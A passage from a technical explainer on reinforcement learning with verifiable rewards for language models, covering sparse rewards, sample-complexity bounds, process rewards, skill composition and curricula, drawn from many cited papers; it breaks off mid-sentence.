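Zhou and Li explain the pattern by applying the softmax gradient to openings instead of complete outputs. If opening $b$ has probability $q_b$ and leads to success with probability $\mu_b$, the gradient on its logit is $q_b(\mu_b - \bar\mu)$, where $\bar\mu$ is the overall success rate. Suppose the model uses one opening 90% of the time and succeeds with it half the time, uses a better one 1% of the time and succeeds with it 80% of the time, and otherwise uses an opening that never works. The common opening's logit then rises eleven times as fast as the better one's, and the better one loses probability. Mei and colleagues' theorem implies that, with exact gradients and fixed success rates, the model would eventually use the better opening almost every time, but a real run may stop long before then.

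The evidence that lost solutions remain available has limits. In a broader test of 276 openings that the late model never used, supplying the opening led to a valid solution only 8.7% of the time, so openings that the model rarely ever used may be much harder to recover. Countdown solutions are also very short, while on ordinary mathematics problems hundreds of tokens follow the first calculation, so later mistakes matter more. Zhou and Li still found that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters varied their first calculation less after reinforcement learning. On a word problem about baking cookies, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After training, it never did so in 64 attempts, though it could still solve the problem.

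Accuracy can improve without this much narrowing. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on several worked solutions per puzzle, and it produced 70.9% of the possible solutions at a single-attempt accuracy of 33.3%. The public GRPO model was more accurate, at 42.9%, but produced only 26.8% of the possible solutions. However, the fine-tuned model learned from solutions a solver had already found, an advantage that reinforcement learning lacks.

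## What happens when no valid output is sampled

The exact gradient gives some credit to every valid output, however rare. A real training run estimates that gradient from a few rollouts per prompt, and an output that doesn't appear among them gets no credit. The chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is pass@$G$, or $1-(1-p)^G$. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of one in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. For the once-in-a-million proof, even 64,000 rollouts on the same theorem, or 4,000 groups of 16, would have about a 6% chance of containing a success. The training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without worked solutions, sampled about 333,000 groups in total, enough for 4,000 groups on each of only 83 problems.

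### Groups that contain only failures

When every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero under both plain REINFORCE and GRPO, so the group provides no learning signal. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every rollout in every group failed, and the code had no bug.

If the theorem is the only prompt, nothing changes the parameters before the first success, so the pass rate stays at its initial value $p_0$. The chance that the first $M$ rollouts all fail is therefore $(1-p_0)^M$, the same as for sampling the base model without training. Giving rare successes more weight can't improve these odds, because the weight has no effect until a success occurs.

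The gradient estimate can be unbiased even if most training runs sample no valid output. Suppose 100 developers each take 64,000 rollouts on the theorem and average them into one update. About six of them sample a valid proof, and their updates are roughly 16 times as large as the true gradient. The average of all 100 updates is about right, but the other 94 developers still have the model they started with.

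### Early evidence from translation

Researchers encountered this problem before RLVR existed. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox et al., 2019) simulated how a translation model chooses a single token. The simulation took starting logits for 30,715 tokens from a trained model and applied REINFORCE, with a reward of 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for the rest. A best token that started in second place became the most likely within 100,000 steps, but one that started third or fourth did not. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. This setup is harder than a pass/fail task because the model can earn a reward of 1 from tokens that are already likely.

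Choshen and colleagues trained a real German-English translation system with reinforcement learning, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, it rose to 30.72. Without a baseline, even a constant reward raises the probability of whatever the model samples, which tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely. They suspected that much of the usual gain came from this concentration. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning has found better outputs.

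A small gradient can also hold back training when sampling is perfect. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\,L\,\kappa\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\kappa$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the logits. With a pass/fail verifier, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a pass rate of one in a million makes the last factor 0.01. The bound is loose here, since with one logit per output the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p$ itself.

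To test the effect without sampling noise, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained the models to favour wrong labels. Reinforcement learning then made little progress in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simple linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, compared with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ for supervised learning. With a pass/fail verifier these are roughly $1/p$ and $\ln(1/p)$, which matches the difference between following the gradients of $p$ and $\log p$.

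The usual adjustments also failed on real text. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate, raising the temperature or adding an entropy bonus lowered it. With a supervised phase first, the reward reached 0.54.

### Outputs that the batch leaves out

An update also changes the probabilities of outputs that nobody sampled, because the softmax keeps the total at one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, calculated this change for a single softmax with one logit per token. Sampled correct tokens get a reward $R_c$, sampled incorrect ones get $R_w$, and unsampled ones get zero. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the total probabilities of the sampled correct and incorrect tokens, and let $S = R_c P_+ + R_w P_-$. A step of size $\eta$ on $N$ samples changes the logit of token $j$ by

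$$\Delta z_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\, p_j\,(R_j - S).$$

For an unsampled token $R_j = 0$, so its logit falls if $S$ is positive and rises if $S$ is negative. To first order, the total probability $Q$ of all correct tokens changes by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S)(1-Q)A + (S - R_w)\,Q\,B + S\big(Q\,U_- - (1-Q)\,U_+\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities of the sampled correct and incorrect tokens, and $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums for the unsampled ones. The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be. The third term shrinks as $N$ grows, because $N$ samples miss a token of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the token contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ on average to $U_+$ or $U_-$. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the total probability of correct tokens rises if there are enough rollouts.

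The total can rise while a rare correct token loses probability. From the same logit changes, the log-probability of an unsampled correct token $b$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_b = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[S(U_+ + U_- - p_b) + (S-R_w)B - (R_c - S)A\Big].$$

Suppose a common solution $a$ has a probability of 0.5, a rare solution $b$ has 0.001, and 499 wrong outputs have 0.001 each. Correct outputs receive a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the batch contains $a$ and eight of the wrong outputs. In units of $\eta/N$, $Q$ then rises by 0.064 and the log-probability of $b$ falls by 0.127. Even if the batch contained every output, including $b$, the log-probability of $b$ would fall, because the logit of $a$ would rise much more than that of $b$. A larger group alone therefore can't protect a rare solution.

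In *BroRL*'s simulation, every correct token gained probability when the number of samples was very large, which seems to contradict this. But apart from one possible "anchor" token, its 10,000 correct tokens all start equally likely, so no common solution can crowd out the others. The simulation also uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each logit's step and so enlarges the steps from small gradients.

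If failures receive negative rewards and no baseline cancels them, a batch containing only failures still changes the model. However, this update adds almost nothing to the probability of a proof that the model samples once in a million attempts, and can reduce it.

Liu and colleagues also tested larger groups on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. They continued training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt. The table gives average single-attempt scores in percent. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

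| Rollouts per prompt | Further training | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The gains from 512 rollouts are consistent but small. Some may come from efficiency, because the larger groups nearly doubled the samples generated per second and raised the share of usable samples from 41% to 62%. The two setups also differed in learning rate and prompts per step, and no runs used intermediate group sizes.

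On a few benchmarks, neither setup improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 rollouts may be too few for the harder problems. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, going from 16 to 512 rollouts raises the chance of at least one success in a group from 1.6% to 40%. At a pass rate of one in a million, the chance with 512 rollouts is 0.05%.

### The cost of going beyond the base model

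How many verifier calls does a model need in order to learn? Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, answered this for a simplified language model. Every output has $L$ tokens, each with $k$ options, and each prompt has exactly one valid output. The probability of the next token is

$$\pi_w(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(x, y_{\le i})\big).$$

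The feature vector $\phi$ has length at most 1 and stays fixed. Training changes only the weights $w$, like training only the last layer of a network. The margin assumption is that some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 scores the right next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any other token, as long as the preceding tokens are right. A larger margin makes the right continuation easier to learn.

If the base model gives the valid output a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can bring the expected error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of verifier calls of order

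$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 12,000 calls. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, it is about 100 million.

The formula holds because, with one valid output and rewards of 0 and 1, each successful rollout produces a supervised step on the correct answer, and failed rollouts don't change the weights. Supervised learning on this model is a convex problem, so gradient descent's total loss can't be much more than that of any fixed weight vector plus a term proportional to that vector's squared distance from the starting weights. A useful choice of fixed vector is $c\,w^*$, where $c$ is a logarithmic factor divided by $\gamma$. It makes wrong tokens very unlikely, and its squared length is about $1/\gamma^2$. The learner therefore makes about $1/\gamma^2$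 mistakes before it becomes reliable.

On each prompt, the algorithm first samples from the current model. If that fails, it draws more samples, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, and needs about $1/\alpha$ attempts to find the valid output, which explains the first term. The second term arises because reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ prompts, and each prompt needs at least one call. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report similar behaviour for ordinary on-policy training, but with a slower guaranteed rate.

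Prompts differ in difficulty, so the result for a whole dataset uses the Likelihood Quantile. This is the probability that the base model gives to the valid output on a prompt near the bottom $\varepsilon$ of the distribution:

$$\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{\alpha : \Pr_x[\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x) \le \alpha] \le \varepsilon\big\}.$$

Suppose the valid output has a probability of 20% on 90% of the prompts, 0.1% on another 8%, and one in a million on the last 2%. For a target error of 15%, the quantile is 20%, because the learner can ignore the harder 10% of prompts. For a target of 5%, the quantile is 0.1%, and for 1%, it is one in a million. The term $1/\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)$, which replaces $1/\alpha$, therefore grows from 5 to 1,000 to a million as the target gets stricter.

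Uniform guessing finds the valid output once in $k^L$ attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts is bounded, but guessing is impractical for long outputs. With 32 options for each of 128 tokens, $k^L$ is more than $10^{192}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that no algorithm that sees only final verdicts can avoid this in the worst case. For some tasks and base models that meet their assumptions, every such algorithm needs at least about $1/(\gamma^2\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon))$ verifier calls, up to logarithmic factors.

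Better pretraining doesn't solve this problem in general either. In the worst case, any pretraining method that sees fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples leaves $\mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)$ at $k^{-L}$ or below. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning has little to add. Reinforcement learning can still help on easier tasks. For example, a base model that solves every problem 10% of the time has an error of 90%, and by the first bound, training can remove most of that error efficiently.

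A synthetic experiment fits the theory. Its prompts came from 32 clusters, and in four of them the valid output had a probability below $10^{-12}$ after pretraining. As expected, on-policy training with final verdicts made no progress on those four in 4,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts. At that pass rate, the about half a million rollouts on those clusters had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing any success.

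The evidence from a real model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and its base version, and neither model solved any of the hardest problems. But a model with a pass rate as high as 4.6% could plausibly fail 64 times in a row, so the experiment can't show that training left the pass rates on those problems unchanged.

### Rewards for correct prefixes

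The exponential cost disappears if a process reward says after each token whether the output is still on the right path. The learner can then retry a single token until it is right and move on to the next. In the worst case, this takes about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(Lk + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

calls, again up to logarithmic factors. For 32 options and 128 tokens, $Lk$ is only 4,096. A base model that gives every right token a reasonable probability lowers the cost further, even if it almost never completes a whole output. In the synthetic experiment, process rewards also raised the average probability of the valid output in the four clusters where final verdicts had failed.

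A reward for partial progress is much harder to build than a verifier of finished answers. For example, Lean can confirm that every step of a partial proof is valid, but not that the steps lead toward the theorem. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a second model to find the first mistake in a failed solution, then reward the steps before it. They prove that, for a simple tree of $L$ steps with few correct paths, learning from final verdicts requires on the order of $2^L/L$ samples, while learning from rewards for correct prefixes needs only about $L$, up to logarithmic factors.

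Failed solutions often contain useful work. *Save the Good Prefix* found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 incorrect rollouts. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 attempts failed, but the model reached a solution at least once when it continued the correct prefixes of those attempts 32 times each. This comparison overstates the benefit of the prefixes, because the model gets up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem.

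### Coverage and the two costs of exploration

Generating an output and checking it are separate costs, and checking may be the larger one if it requires a long computation or an expert's time. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how far clever exploration can reduce each. Their measure of coverage is

$$C = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

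where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty. A small $C$ means good coverage. If $\pi^*$ nearly always writes a proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts, $C$ is about a million.

The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of outputs from the base model but sends a pair to the verifier only if its features differ enough from those of earlier pairs. With $d$ features, the number of such pairs is at most a polynomial in $d$, however many outputs the model generates. The algorithm then fits a linear reward model to the verifier's results and uses it to select among further samples. The number of verifier calls doesn't depend on $C$, but the number of samples does. For the rare proof, the algorithm could skip most of the checking but would still have to generate about a million outputs.

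Foster and colleagues proved that this second cost is unavoidable in general. With rewards that differ by at most 1, any algorithm that makes far fewer verifier calls than there are possible outputs must, in the worst case, draw on the order of

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

samples, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The proof hides one good output among many. An algorithm can wait for the base model to produce it, or it can search for parameters that make it likely, but the number of directions to search grows exponentially with $d$.

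Plain RLVR tests only outputs sampled from the policies it trains. A further theorem shows that, if a standard conjecture in computational complexity holds, no algorithm with this restriction can match SpannerSampling's efficiency in both verifier calls and computing time on every problem of this kind, whatever loss function it uses.

Coverage can be much better when measured per token than over whole outputs. If the best policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of twenty choices, the ratio is 2 per token but about a million for the whole output. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that receives only final rewards, yet the computation it needs depends on the ratio per token. The algorithm has to restart generation from partial outputs, and it relies on the assumption that the best policy has the same linear form at every token. Under this assumption, the value of a partial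 output is easy to predict from its features, but that may not hold for a half-finished proof.

Most of the assumptions behind these theorems do not hold for real language models. Training usually changes the features as well as the last layer, most problems have many valid outputs, and verifiers make mistakes. The lower bounds show only that some tasks are this hard, and mathematics and programming may not be among them, for example because practice on one problem may teach a model skills required for another.

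### A task with no initial reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a task that it never solved at the start. The prompt describes a graph with ten branches of ten nodes around a centre, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Its success rate stayed at zero with Dr. GRPO and with three other methods meant to provide better feedback or encourage more varied answers. On small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, it learned the task with all four methods.

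VinePPO scores each step of a solution by sampling several completions from just before and just after it and comparing their success rates. When every completion fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. Feedback of this kind comes from the same verifier as the final reward, so it also provides no signal when no valid output is sampled.

Another method uses a different model, the prover, to complete the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve the large graphs 65% and 85% of the time, which gave nonzero scores to about half or more of the steps. The trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training, so steps that helped a prover didn't help the model. The process-reward theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming exact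 feedback on whether each prefix is correct.

The fourth method, which directly rewards getting at least one success in several attempts, put such large weights on failures that training became unstable.

Changing the training data worked better. Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes each, which the model could sometimes solve. The model then learned to solve the large graphs too, using unmodified Dr. GRPO.

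## How training on some problems raises success on others

Prakash and Buvanesh's model never solved a large graph until they added smaller graphs to its training data. The smaller graphs could help because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one problem also changes the probabilities of answers to other problems, including answers that nobody has sampled. If every output had its own logit, training on one prompt would not change the answer probabilities for any other.

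### How one update changes other outputs

Suppose the model samples an output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and the output gets an advantage of $A$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta A\, s_\theta(x,y)$. To find the effect on another output $y'$ for a prompt $x'$, take the dot product of this change with the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$, which is the score function of $y'$. To first order,

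$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; s_\theta(x,y) \cdot s_\theta(x',y').$$

Rewarding $y$ makes $y'$ more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative. With one logit per output, different prompts share no parameters, so the dot product between them is zero. The effect of a whole batch is the sum of the contributions of all its rollouts. The formula holds for small, plain gradient steps. Optimisers such as AdamW can change the size and even the sign of the effect.

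A choice between two tokens shows how both signs arise. Let the model describe each prompt by a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and compute each token's logit as the dot product of $\phi(x)$ with that token's weights. Suppose the same token is right for both prompts, with probability $p$ on the first and $p'$ on the second. The dot product of the two score functions is then

$$2\,(1-p)(1-p')\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

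If the second prompt instead needs the other token, and $p'$ is that token's probability, the expression has a minus sign in front. When two prompts have similar features, training on one therefore raises success on the other if they need the same token and lowers it if they need different ones.

The factor $1-p'$ is close to 1 when the right token is rare, so a success on an easy prompt can multiply a one-in-a-million probability by about as much as it would a one-in-a-hundred one. Direct training on the hard prompt starts much more slowly, because the average update there is proportional to the rare token's probability.

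### Two skills in sequence

Suppose a task needs two skills, one after the other, and the model uses each correctly 1% of the time. If the skills are independent, it solves the task in 0.01% of attempts, and about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts contains a success. Easier prompts that need one of the skills have a pass rate of 1%, so about one group in seven contains a success. If training on the easier prompts raises each skill to 90%, the model will solve the combined task 81% of the time, even if it has never trained on the combined task.

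We can apply the formula by giving each skill one logit that sets the odds of using it correctly on every prompt. For a success on the easy prompt, which needs only the first skill, the score function is 0.99 for that skill's logit and zero for the other. For a joint success, it is 0.99 for both. The dot product is positive (0.98), so every success on the easy prompt makes joint success more likely.

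With exact gradients, raising one skill's success rate from 1% to 90% by training on its own prompts takes about 122 units of time, and training both skills in turn takes about 243. Training only on the combined task takes about 5,200 units, because success at one skill is rewarded only when the other also succeeds.

This calculation assumes that a skill practised alone works just as well inside a longer task, which is often false for language models.

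### Experiments on combining skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or sorting the letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16". Yuan and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does by showing it the definitions, collecting its correct worked answers, and fine-tuning it on those answers with the definitions removed. In a second stage, the model saw only function names and learned from a pass/fail reward. The test problems combined functions that this second stage had left out.

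One copy of the model practised only single functions in the second stage and reached about 90% on them. If the skills had carried over perfectly, it would have scored 81% on problems that apply two functions and 73% on problems that apply three. It scored far lower, while a copy that practised pairs of functions did much better.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
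| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice on pairs also helped with longer combinations. Accuracy on combinations of four functions rose from 1% to about 15%. On combinations of five, a model that had practised both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Because the gap grew with more attempts, training must have done more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

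The errors suggest that combining functions is a separate skill. On three-function problems, the models in the first two rows of the table ignored the combination in more than half of their answers and often misread the order of the functions in the rest. The model that had practised pairs of functions never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

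This skill carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both the string functions and Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li used. Reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions then raised the model's accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35%, although this training contained no Countdown puzzles. Training on single functions alone raised it only to about 20%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely at the puzzles.

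Other studies found that practice on separate skills often isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on individual skills does not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them, while training on the combined tasks improves both.

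Training on separate skills sometimes helps a model solve problems that combine them. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered features such as moving walls and gravity separately. On unseen combinations of two features, the model's success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because the model can merge two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea to connect them.

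If a model needs practice at combining skills, short combinations may be enough to start with. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Adding two-part problems to training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports an apparent counterexample. Its models had learned individual calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and then practised chains of three to five calculations. They improved only if their earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine string functions through reinforcement learning alone. But that model started with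 pairs, while the finite-field models went straight to longer chains, which may have been too hard to produce any rewards.

### Long plateaus and sudden learning

Sun and colleagues also studied problems that their model couldn't solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from the computer game *Manufactoria*, in which the model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language for the benchmark, so the model couldn't have seen solutions during pretraining. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family, which implies an average pass rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence.

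Sun and colleagues first trained with a pass/fail reward and made no progress. They then rewarded the fraction of test cases that each program passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and hardly any program passed every test. After they switched back to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed quickly to nearly 100%.

The DELTA paper calls the jump "grokking", meaning sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress, and describes it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The shape of the curve alone doesn't show that a discovery happened then, because following the exact gradient for a single rare output also produces a long plateau and then a sudden rise. Each training step in DELTA had 768 rollouts, so at a pass rate of 0.1%, more than half of the steps would contain a success. The model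 could therefore learn steadily while its success rate still looked flat.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed what changed during such a period. They pretrained a small model on a game of string replacements, in which a rule might turn "dff" into "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol. On the harder problems, a solution that made one replacement at a time would exceed the 256-token limit, so the model had to merge several replacements into one.

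Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but it solved ten of the 16 easiest at least once. Most training problems were at the same level as those 16. At first, successful solutions mainly used single replacements. Valid merged replacements began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single ones at around 12,500. The model could then solve even the hardest problems within 16 attempts, although they were harder than any in its training set.

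Filtered fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and its model made many more invalid replacements. The verifier checked only the format and the final symbol, so a successful output could contain invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that GRPO suppresses such steps because it compares successes with failures. Suppose an invalid step appears in three of four successes and in 11 of 12 failures. The negative advantages of those 11 failures outweigh the positive advantages of the three successes, so GRPO makes the step less common.

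This can't be the whole explanation. The step appears in 14 of the 16 outputs (88%) but in only 75% of the successes, so a model that imitates only the successes should also use it less. The gap may depend partly on fine-tuning details, such as the number of training updates on each batch of old successes.

### What pretraining has to supply

Reinforcement learning needs some initial successes, and these come from what the model has already learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models learned beforehand. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. A solution counted as correct only if both its steps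 and its answer were right.

Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with two to ten operations, but it never raised pass@128, which was already near its maximum. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. The gains reached 42% when the training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but disappeared when the problems were far too hard. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed: some tested models on familiar problems with little room for improvement, while others used unfamiliar problems that the models could sometimes solve.

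A second experiment varied how much pretraining data came from a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. This data contained only problems with two operations. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed in the new setting, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from there. When it made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

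Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and midtraining, in which the model imitated worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems in that range. For harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, using 80% was better. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the harder problems.

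Supervised training on the basic skills can also prepare a model better than supervised training on the full task. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate solutions to combined problems scored 10.5% on the hardest kind of test. A copy that first learned the separate skills and then was trained on combined problems with reinforcement learning scored 36.9%.

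Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pretraining more precisely in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned from records of human games, then from lines of play written out as reasoning, and finally from puzzles where only a completely correct solution earned a reward. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining did better on puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Models with more pretraining data also tended to improve faster.

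The chess models show that transfer can be harmful too. The test puzzles had no board positions in common with the training puzzles, so training could affect them only through shared parameters. On easy test puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but other times it strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. Shen and colleagues think these mixed effects explain why single-attempt accuracy rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. Moves below their 5% threshold were not necessarily hard to sample, since a move with a probability of 4% would appear in about half of all groups of 16 rollouts.

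### Problems within reach of one another

In these experiments, reinforcement learning on hard problems worked when there was a chain of easier problem sets leading up to them. The model must sometimes solve problems in the first set, and learning to solve each set must raise the pass rate on the next enough to produce rewards there.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple model in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). The prompt describes two separate chains of points linked by arrows and names a starting point. The model moves from point to point until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that chain is the one it started on.

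If the starting point is next to the end, one correct step earns the reward, so training makes the model more likely to follow the arrows. From a distant starting point, an untrained model wanders back and forth between the chains. It reaches the right end about half the time by luck, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

The theorems concern a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. If enough of the training examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to follow the arrows, and the number of training steps this takes grows only polynomially with chain length. The model can then handle starting points at any distance. If the share of examples that start near the end shrinks to zero, the model's behaviour stays almost the same even after exponentially many training steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also show that the model could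 represent much less efficient solutions that earn nearly as much reward, so the choice of training examples affects which method it learns.

Progress also depends on the gaps between difficulty levels. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of problems that need different numbers of steps. If each level is only moderately longer than the one before, progress on one level soon produces rewards on the next. If the gap is large, the model must become almost perfect at the shorter problems before the longer ones give any useful signal, so performance plateaus for a long time and then jumps suddenly.

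Suppose a model solves ten-step problems 90% of the time and is equally reliable at every step. It will solve 20-step problems 81% of the time and 100-step problems 35% of the time, but 1,000-step problems only 0.003% of the time. To solve 12% of the 1,000-step problems, it would need a pass rate of about 98% on the ten-step ones. At that rate, about 70% of groups of 16 rollouts on the ten-step problems contain only successes, so the model learns nothing from them.

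Direct training on hard problems can fail even with a large token budget. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on problems that apply four string functions in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3% after 80 million tokens. A supervised warm-up on combinations raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. On an easier set of functions, which don't change the string's length, accuracy reached about 61% with the warm-up and subsequent training but again stayed below 3% with direct training.

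The easier problems must also teach something that the harder ones need. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of training a model for their target puzzles, which ask whether a tape contains a given sequence of colours. Both began with the same basic puzzles. When training continued with other pattern-matching puzzles, the model went on to solve nearly all the target puzzles. It never got far on them when training continued instead with about equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers.

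Partial credit has the same limitation. On a harder *Manufactoria* family, the reward for passing individual tests rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Counting steps may be a poor way to order problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the expressions that models learned to write in Countdown. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, before deeply nested ones. Among expressions of the same depth, they had persistent trouble with those nested on the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

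### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

A developer with a large collection of problems can try to pick those that the model is ready to learn from. For GRPO with large groups, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, write the length of the average gradient on one problem as

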